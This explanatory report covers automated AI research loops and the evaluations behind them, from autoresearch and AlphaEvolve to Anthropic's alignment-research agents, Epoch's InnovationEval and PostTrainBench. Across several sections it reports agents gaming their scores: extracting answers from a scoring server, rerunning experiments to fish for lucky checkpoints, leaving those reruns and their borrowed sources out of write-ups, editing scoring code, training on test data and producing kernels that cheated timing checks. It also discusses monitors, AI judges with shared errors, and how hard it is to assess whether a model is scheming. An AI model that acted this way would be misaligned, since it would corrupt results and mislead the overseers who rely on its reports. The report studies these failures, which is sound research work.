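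The effect can be large when the test is small. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied a similar loop in which language models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a fixed set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

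False gains were most misleading when the model already had good instructions. In one set of runs with 16 questions, the loop reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks where the real changes were −2.2 points and zero. False gains may also become more misleading over a night of autoresearch, since the easy gains come first. In SkyPilot's run, the first 200 experiments lowered the loss by 0.022, while the last 200 or so lowered it by less than 0.0001 each. The agent was still testing as many changes by then, but it had much less real improvement left to find.

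### What it costs to rule out luck

The simplest remedy is to repeat each run with different seeds and average the scores. Averaging n runs divides the noise by √n, so eight runs reduce it to about 0.35σ. Running each of the 40 experiments eight times would take almost 27 hours instead of three hours and 20 minutes. Retesting only the nine changes that the agent kept at O'Reilly would take 72 more runs, or six hours, but it would miss any good change that the agent discarded because it scored badly by chance.

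Another remedy is to accept only gains larger than noise is likely to produce. Suppose the agent knows the current version's true score from repeated runs. To have at most a 5% chance of accepting any of 40 useless changes, it should accept only gains above about 3σ. This requires no extra runs per change, but a real gain of 2σ will pass only about 15% of the time. With eight runs per change, a threshold of about 1.1σ gives the same protection, and the 2σ gain passes more than 99% of the time.

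Setting such a threshold requires a good estimate of the noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of design choices in small language models, first estimated the noise from single runs of 16 configurations, assuming that most of the choices made no difference. The estimated uncertainty in each choice's effect was 0.0102 nats (a unit of loss), but repeated runs implied only about 0.0018 for the same comparison. A threshold based on the first estimate would have been more than five times too strict and would have rejected many real effects.

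Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* combined repeated runs with a threshold. In August 2026, the AI company tested 18 models on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to train its model eight times, with random seeds it could not change, and reach an average loss below 3.27859. A method with a true average loss of exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand tries. This implies that the loss varied by only about 0.0013 between single runs, so even a small improvement could be detected after eight.

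The better agents tested borderline results on three seeds and went to eight only when the result looked promising. Some noticed that two methods run on the same seed share much of their random variation, so small differences are easier to detect without extra runs. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) gives a reason why this might work. After training seven extra models, Thomas found that the random starting weights mattered quite a lot, while randomness later in training had little effect.

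The weaker agents dismissed ideas too readily, which is the opposite mistake to accepting noise as an improvement. They abandoned whole families of ideas after a bad result on one random seed, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea did not work. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Owen's interviewee had worried about this kind of error, and keeping experiments short does not prevent it.

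All autoresearch experiments use the same validation text, so some changes may help only on that text. Scoring the final model on a fresh test set checks for this without further training. The score can still reflect luck in the starting weights, so a full check also needs a retrained model. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) ran agents on the autoresearch task with separate development and test evaluations, and let them optimise only for the development evaluation. In Hu and Tang's loops, 64 unused questions were enough to remove the average exaggeration, at about a tenth of the cost of the search, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

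Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting changes during the search, but none gave better final results than keeping every apparent gain. One common statistical test lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on one task because it rejected too many good changes. Their loops rewrote instructions, so the result may not carry over to loops that rewrite training code. But it suggests that a search that takes little compute can tolerate a fair number of false gains as long as someone measures the final version properly. Errors matter much more in the report of what the search achieved.

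### How many gains survived?

At least two of the 15 gains in Karpathy's first plot did not reproduce. After a later run, Karpathy noted that the new random seed had not helped there, and that the gain from raising the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of training had not reproduced either.

The evidence from the two-day run is better. Karpathy applied its roughly 20 changes to a larger model, and the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This shows that the changes helped as a group, but a few of them could easily have been useless, even though VentureBeat writes that they "transferred perfectly". Kahn also points out that the larger model was still fairly small. Karpathy later reported that a second round had cut the time to 1.65 hours, partly through changes to the model's structure.

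In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 runs over two weeks in the spring, using some 14,000 chip-hours. They readily added components but rarely tried removing any. When the company had one of them remove components one at a time and retune some of the settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, because some of the components it had kept were harmful. These pruning rounds took only about 5% of all runs.

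Repeating experiments on the same chip would not have caught every false gain in SkyPilot's run. The agent was using two types of chip, and the same code scored about 0.005 better on the faster one because it fitted more training into five minutes. That difference was five times the largest gain the agent found late in the night. The agent worked out the cause itself and began to screen ideas on the slower chips and confirm the best on the faster ones. Some rankings then changed. For example, one setting for the end of training sometimes won on the slower chip but consistently lost on the faster one.

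If 9% more training steps can reverse a ranking, a five-minute experiment is weak evidence about a training run that lasts for months. Several of the changes autoresearch favoured, such as smaller batches, helped because they fit more updates into the time limit, and they may not help when the limit is longer. But some small-scale discoveries carry over. METR (2026) notes that Muon, an optimizer (a method for updating a model's weights) that came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, is now part of large models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. The section on large training runs covers gains that disappear at full scale.

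The speedrun results also help explain why reliable agents were not producing breakthroughs. Failed experiments did little harm here, and the eight-run test kept false records out. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, closed about 82% of the gap between the starting method and the human record. Yet none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. In the spring, when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents could not beat the starting method. A shortage of ideas explains this better than frequent mistakes do, although the company says the narrow task may be partly to blame.

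### AlphaEvolve, the industrial version

Google DeepMind had been using a similar loop internally before autoresearch appeared. In its AlphaEvolve system, announced in May 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program, and automatic evaluators run and score each version. AlphaEvolve keeps a pool of promising versions, while autoresearch builds on a single best one, so one lucky score is less likely to steer AlphaEvolve's whole search.

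One of AlphaEvolve's targets was the kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. A kernel is a small piece of code that runs directly on the chip. The scorer measured how fast each version ran on matrix sizes from real use. Google DeepMind used half of the sizes for the search and held back the other half for testing. The winning version was 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that this kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the total. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, by up to 32.5%. A scheduling rule it found for Google's data centres recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

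Kernel optimization suits an automatic loop even better than autoresearch's task does. An evaluator can time a kernel many times in a few seconds, so luck has little effect on the result, and it can catch mistakes by comparing the output with the old kernel's. A speedup is also likely to carry over to full scale, because a large training run performs the same multiplication over and over.

The scorer still has to be hard to game. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* describes a 2026 report by the company Recursive, whose automated search produced kernels that looked fast but were invalid. Some stored earlier outputs instead of computing new ones, and others exploited how the test measured time. Recursive had to strengthen its correctness checks before it could trust a faster time. It also kept people inspecting the results, and acknowledged that errors could still get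 through. Autoresearch has less protection, because its rule against changing the scoring code is only a line in the agent's instructions.

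## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: strong scores, and what scores leave out

Autoresearch and the nanoGPT speedrun both give an agent a number it can use to judge whether a change worked. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, usually lacks such a measure. For two experiments, researchers at Anthropic therefore chose alignment problems where a score could serve as a proxy for progress.

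### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This setup stands in for a future problem, in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the student had four billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The agents could see the teacher's guesses but not the correct answers.

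The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct answers. A method that gets the student to 75% then has a PGR of 0.75.

Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own sandbox, and they shared findings and code through a forum. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server that held the answers. The agents' best method reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

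The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they put in more hours and could invent methods, while the two human researchers tuned known ones. People also helped the agents by giving each one a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from, such as changing the weight given to different training examples. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on a few similar ideas and scored almost three times the human result instead of four times, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

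### How the agents gamed the score

The researchers tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on, but they did not predict any of the reward hacking that followed. In one task, the student had to judge whether solutions to math problems were correct. An agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. In a similar task with computer programs, agents ran the programs against tests of their own to find out which ones worked.

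Some agents used the scoring server to find the correct answers. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one of them, and submitted again. If the score rose, the new prediction was right. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of, but the same method could extract every answer to a 1,000-example test in about 1,000 submissions. Other agents trained models with many random seeds, picked the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

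Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Even without cheating, a score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of many submissions, so results on other data are better evidence.

### Did the winning methods transfer?

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to the math and programming tasks, retuning their settings but leaving the methods unchanged. Anthropic reports these scores:

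| Method | Math | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat replies | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best on chat replies | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

The second method relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer on programs than on math.

A similar weakness appeared when Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct, partly from the strong model's own predictions, and trains on the corrected labels. It had scored 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it produced a gain of only half a point, which was within the noise. The model's predictions on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those predictions too crudely, and they tested no other method on Sonnet 4,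 so the failure is weak evidence about the others. But it does show that a high score on small models can come from a feature of those models or their data.

Testing on data from another source does not always expose methods that exploit patterns in the data. In the math and programming tasks, such methods also did well on the researchers' separate test sets, because those sets contained the same patterns. For example, an agent that picks the most common answer will do well on any set of math problems where the most common answer is usually right.

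### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built stronger defences into the experiment. The agents, now copies of Claude Opus 4.8, had to design recipes for post-training, which is further training for a model that can already answer questions. Each recipe was meant to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour in a small model of two to seven billion parameters.

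Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. The agent reads a shared survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper that describes the method, before any results exist.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies a stronger model's answers. Another monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
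4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result.

Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not extract answers by changing one prediction at a time. The operating system also blocked them from reading the test data, which is a stronger barrier than the written instruction that protects autoresearch's scoring code.

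Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed, and it then took the geometric mean. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another gets 20% in this system, compared with 42.5% in an ordinary average. An agent therefore had to improve on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues report the following results for the best methods:

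| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Size of the larger model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Says what it knows is false, under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
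| Privacy violation | Misuses personal information | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Does harm to gain an unneeded advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds confident when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then ran a leading method for each failure on a larger model, and the gains persisted.

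Twenty-eight safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of the margin is luck. Chen and colleagues use these results to argue for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the methods that agents find.

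The researchers found cheating much less often than in the first experiment, though their monitoring software may have missed some. The software flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases the agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

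### What the benchmarks missed

The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations meant to bring out a behaviour and a judge rates the responses from 1 (safest) to 10. They did not use this audit to select methods in the main experiment, so it is a fairer test than the benchmarks. The agents' methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure, and this was also true on the larger models.

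The improvements varied more than the benchmark scores suggest. The table shows 82% of the gap closed for deception and 79% for prompt injection. In three-turn audits, the prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to the safest possible rating. The deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way. The benchmark and audit scales are not strictly comparable, but the benchmarks evidently missed much of the deception that appeared in the audits.

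Most of the later progress on the benchmarks also did not show up in the audit. For each of these two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard. A method near the middle scored 5.4 on deception and 2.5 on prompt injection, almost the same as the winners. With so few methods, the researchers cannot tell whether the gains had stopped or had become too small to detect.

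Results were much worse when a team of agents had only one benchmark to improve. On prompt injection, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on one the team had not seen, and it made the model worse on another. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different single benchmark, had the same problem. Using several dissimilar benchmarks made the search far more tolerant of errors, because a trick that works on one usually fails on the others.

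Other losses went undetected because the check for them was too weak. The evaluator rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities, but it used only 200 to 300 questions per ability, so a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points before the drop counted as significant. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten passed. A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops the word "reliably" from the title and describes general abilities as "largely" preserved.

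A model can also look safer by refusing to help. In another run, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring method reached 48, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The best acceptable method scored 21.6. The researchers had foreseen this shortcut and prepared a check for it. Without that check, the reported improvement would have been more than twice as large, and the resulting model would have been less useful.

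The most ambitious test used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the agent tried over 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. In this test the agent optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri no longer served as an independent test. The result covers ten known failures and does not show that the model was almost as safe as the released one.

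### When no score settles the matter

The researchers found all of these shortcomings because they had something else to compare the score with. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider what happens when no such comparison is available. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

They examine a plan that several researchers have proposed. Agents study whether the next, more capable generation of AI is safe. If the evidence is good enough, a company puts the new generation to work, and it helps to study the one after that. At each stage, someone has to combine all the evidence into an overall assessment of how likely the new model is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The argument holds even if the agents doing the research are not scheming and only make honest mistakes.

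Researchers can't directly measure whether a model would do serious harm, because it isn't safe to give a possibly dangerous model the chance. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how far the results apply. Experts may disagree about that judgement, and people may be wrong in consistent ways. If agents learn from human approval of such judgements, they will learn the same mistakes.

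Bowkis and colleagues expect these errors to be harder for people to spot than human ones. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model can tell that it is being tested. As agents produce more research, reviewers have less time for each piece, and eventually some arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

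Some of this is speculative, but agents already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time. People can still catch most such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks where they can't.

### Ten studies with one flaw

Even if each study is sound on its own, someone can still combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten may assume the same theory of why AI models behave as they do. If so, they are not ten separate reasons for confidence, because an error in that theory would undermine them all.

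Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a safe model passes every study, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing all ten. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is, the studies pass any model. The chance that an unsafe model passes n studies is then

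0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ

| Number of studies | Independent | Sharing one doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 10% |

Someone who began by thinking the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should still see a 9% chance that it is unsafe after it passes ten studies. Treating the studies as independent would wrongly put that chance at 0.1%. Ninety more studies of the same kind would hardly change the 9%. A single test of the theory the studies share would cut the chance that an unsafe model passes from about 10% to about 5%, even if the test would expose a false theory only half the time. This is a good reason to test shared assumptions, but researchers can only test the ones somebody has noticed.

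Research on AI judges, meaning models that grade other models' answers, shows how strongly their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between the errors of any two, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. With that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

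*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that its ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Judges trained in the same way from different random seeds shared more errors than different models did, but judges from different model families still shared some. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 judges were unanimously wrong on 50 questions across three datasets. Some of these shared errors may occur because certain questions are hard for every model, not because the models share a particular flaw. Even then, agreement on a hard question is weaker evidence than it looks.

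These judges were answering short questions, not assessing research, so the exact figures will not apply to research. But shared errors could easily have occurred in the Anthropic experiments too. In the August experiment, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, and ran and judged the audits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The agents trained small models from other companies, and some of the benchmarks used fixed rules instead of AI judges, which gives some protection.

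The agents' ideas were also very similar. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The similarity did little harm to the benchmark scores. In an area without benchmarks, though, a hundred such results would be closer to repeats of one study than to independent studies.

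### Proposals, and a partial reply

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for work that people cannot judge well. One is to train them on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before designing new ones. But nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without being able to judge the harder task.

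The other is scalable oversight, a family of methods that break a hard judgement into smaller questions for people to check. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue until their disagreement narrows to one point that a person can decide. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard to judge, and current methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

They also propose experiments that could show how serious the problem is. Researchers could give agents the records of finished projects whose results the agents have not seen, and ask them to continue the work. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers, and another could try to find them with help from agents. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people would have time to check properly.

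The Anthropic experiments suggest a reply, part of which Chen and colleagues make explicitly. They argue that their kind of research is relatively safe to automate because success is measured on benchmarks chosen in advance and doesn't depend on a person's open-ended judgement. Many known failures already have such benchmarks, so agents working on them can make thousands of mistakes and still produce something useful.

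Anthropic's summary of the first experiment suggests that if agents found a way for weak teachers to train strong students in many areas, people could use it to train agents on work that is hard to score. This is still only a hope because the test on Sonnet 4 failed, but such a method would answer the objection more directly than more benchmarks would.

The experiments only partly answer the objection from Bowkis and colleagues. They show that it does not apply to all alignment research, but its proponents never claimed that it did. People also still have to choose the benchmarks, and the difference between using one benchmark and several shows how much that choice matters. METR's staff found in November that agents were still poor at designing evaluations, so agents are not yet ready to take over this job. Chen and colleagues accept that agents have no benchmark to work toward when a failure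 is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it.

### Does safety research tolerate less error?

Safety research tolerates about as much error as capability research in the search for methods. A bad recipe for reducing sycophancy wastes half an hour on one chip, much like a bad idea in autoresearch. But safety research needs a higher standard for accepting results, because researchers in the two fields discover their remaining mistakes in different ways.

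Somebody will probably notice if a claimed improvement in capability is false, because the next model will be weaker or more expensive than expected. But if a safety assessment is wrong, the model may behave well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm. Ordinary science corrects many of its errors when later work builds on them and fails. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research cannot rely on this when the first sign of an error could be a catastrophe.

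The plan to use each generation of models to assess the next also relies on a long series of assessments. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong and nothing exposes the mistake, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. Even that is optimistic, because after one wrong assessment a misaligned model would be helping to produce the evidence for the next.

The contrast between safety and capability research is weaker for today's models. Their misbehaviour is often easy to see, and companies can correct it after release, so safety research gets some of the same feedback as capability research. Capability research also involves decisions that benchmarks can't settle, such as which direction to pursue for the next year, but the usual result of a poor choice is slower progress.

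Automation may therefore speed up alignment and capability research unequally. Agents can already try hundreds of recipes that each take half an hour to run against a fixed test, but some failures may appear only after a capable agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could fall behind capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

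## Epoch AI's InnovationEval: lucky reruns reported as progress

Anthropic's alignment agents could succeed with any recipe that raised a fixed set of scores, even a familiar one. Epoch AI's InnovationEval is meant to test whether agents can make discoveries. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which an agent has to invent a machine learning technique that works as well as one from a recent paper by human researchers. The agent does the whole project, from idea to write-up. It must not have seen the paper in training, and it works in a sandbox without internet access, so it can't look up the answer.

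For the first round, published in October 2026, Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026). The model attempts a problem, receives feedback such as an error message or a correct solution, and then rechecks its attempt to see which words now seem less likely to be right. Training moves its original predictions towards those it makes with the feedback, so the model learns where a failed attempt went wrong.

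The standard method, GRPO, gives the whole attempt a single score. SDPO beat a well-tuned version of GRPO by 70.2% to 66.6% on science questions and tool use, and by 48.8% to 41.2% on competitive programming.

Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip) and asked them to beat a strong existing method. A training run in the SDPO paper uses four chips for about six hours. If the agents' runs were a similar size, each agent had enough GPU-hours for about 125 of them. At $3 per GPU-hour, one run costs about $70, over 200 times as much as one of SkyPilot's experiments.

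Neither agent's method came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but Sol seems to have copied earlier methods it had access to. The method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the agent claimed it did.

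Owen and Bye nevertheless say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between a baseline and the top human entries, but the benchmark's seven tasks came from research competitions and are too different from InnovationEval's for a direct comparison.

### Fishing for a better score

When their ideas did not work, both agents began to repeat nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Owen and Bye think this was probably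 reward hacking, but they leave open how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

Scoring a run by its best moment makes it easy to report a lucky rerun as progress. Hübotter and colleagues report the highest accuracy that each method reached within one hour and within five. That is fair if every method gets the same number of runs, because luck then helps them all about equally. But an agent that adds runs will tend to get a higher maximum by luck alone. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten will typically beat their average by about 1.5 points. That is a fifth of SDPO's gain in programming and two-fifths of its gain on science questions and tool use, so a method that has no effect could look better than Sol's did after the adjustment.

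Autoresearch kept useless changes because of the same selection effect, but here the agents exploited it knowingly. Rerunning would have been good practice if the agents had averaged the results, as the speedrun required.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work even where the agents' reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reviewer could therefore check every sentence, find nothing false, and still believe that the agent had made a useful discovery. An AI reviewer might do no better, since *MLRC-Bench* found that AI judges' ratings of how innovative a method was did not match how well it worked.

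Such misreporting is much rarer in ordinary programming. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. That figure covers only severe cases, and two agents in InnovationEval are too few to give a rate. The difference still makes sense, because most programming requests have a solution that the agent can find, while an agent that has used 3,000 GPU-hours without inventing anything can honestly report only failure. Sol may also be unusually prone to cheating, since METR detected a record amount in its June evaluation.

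### Agents that already knew the method

Several newer models came out while Epoch was working on the test. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details, so they did not have to invent anything. They still did not match SDPO.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, although it had searched for "SDPO" in the code Epoch supplied. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. The change it then presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score. Fable 5 did not succeed either, even though Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

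Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, and not only coming up with them, remains a bottleneck. If a lack of ideas had been the only obstacle, supplying the idea should have been enough. The code was probably the smaller part of the problem, because Hübotter and colleagues say SDPO needs only minor changes to a standard training program. Getting it to work well takes more care. To make training more stable, they used a slowly changing copy of the model as the teacher and changed how they measured the difference between two sets of predictions. They also searched for the best settings. Even then, SDPO finished behind GRPO in three of the ten combinations of model and task on science questions and tool use.

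An agent can therefore implement SDPO correctly and still get a disappointing result. It then has to work out whether the idea, the code or the settings is to blame. Fable 5.1 gave up at that stage, much like the weaker agents in the nanoGPT speedrun. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (covered in the next section) also found that agents could do all the engineering unaided but still fail to answer the research question.

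Another possible explanation is that the request for a novel technique discouraged agents that knew SDPO from copying it. Astra did not mention its source, which would fit this explanation. The experiment that gave Fable 5 the paper is better evidence about execution, but it involved only one model and one method.

The evaluation has so far used only one target paper and a few agents, and newer models have since appeared. Epoch plans to repeat it but will need a new paper each time, because newer models will probably have been trained on the previous one. The comparison is also somewhat hard on the agents, because SDPO is a published success and most failed attempts to improve on GRPO stay unpublished. Many human teams with the same budget would also fail, so two unsuccessful agent projects do not show that agents are worse than typical human teams.

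### PostTrainBench and the penalty for cheating

A broader test from March 2026 set an easier goal. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave each agent a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no post-training, and ten hours on one chip to improve it on a chosen benchmark. The agents could use the internet and any training method they liked. Four small base models and seven benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to health advice, made 28 combinations. The average scores were as follows:

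| Model tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5% |
| Base model with a few worked examples in its prompt | 18.1% |
| Best agent's models (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2% |
| Developers' own post-trained models | 51.1% |

Most of the agents' improvement was fairly basic. Base models often lose points by answering in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt correct much of that without any training. But progress was fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 more than doubled that within about half a year.

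Agents sometimes beat a model's own developers on narrow tasks. On function calling, where a model has to write a correct command for another program, GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own post-trained version scored 67%. But Google was building a model for many uses, and the agent was optimizing for only one benchmark. The result was also unusual for this agent, which averaged 30.8% on function calling across all four base models.

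The rules barred agents from training on the benchmark's test data, changing the scoring script or using any model other than the one assigned. Early versions of the test relied more on the instructions to enforce these rules. In those versions, one agent altered the scoring software to raise its results, and another downloaded a model that its developer had already post-trained. Rank and colleagues rewrote the instructions and added a judge, an AI agent that reads the code from each run and looks for forbidden data or models. If the judge finds either, the run receives the base model's score.

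Some later violations were less obvious. In an audit of newly added agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination, meaning that test questions or answers had got into the training data. Opus 4.6 had 12 of them in 84 runs. In one script, it copied test problems and renamed the functions, leaving the logic and test cases unchanged. It also studied which test questions its model got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to train a working model and submitted the developer's finished model instead.

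Some contamination looks accidental. The function-calling data is labeled "train" online but contains the evaluation questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this. Accidental contamination affects the score in the same way as deliberate copying.

The penalty removes false gains from the results, but it is a weak deterrent. Suppose a base model scores 13%, honest training would raise it to 25%, and training on the test data would raise it to 70%. Cheating then gives a higher average score unless the judge catches at least 79% of cases:

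(70 − 25) / (70 − 13) ≈ 0.79

The instructions did not mention the penalty, so the agents were probably not taking these odds into account. But a company that used such scores to train its agents, or to choose between them, could end up rewarding the ones that cheat. Setting the penalty well below the base model's score would reduce this problem, though it would also punish agents more harshly when the judge makes a mistake, which Rank and colleagues acknowledge may happen.

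The judge's instructions also covered only data and models. An agent could run the scoring script any number of times and keep the model that happened to score highest, as the InnovationEval agents did, without breaking either rule.

### Errors that adapt to the check

One flaw in a scorer can invalidate reported gains. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an automated system for writing kernels, and reported that many of its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outside users soon found that some of the speed-ups were false, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana acknowledged that the system had bypassed the correctness check in the evaluation code. Recursive's search had a similar problem a year later.

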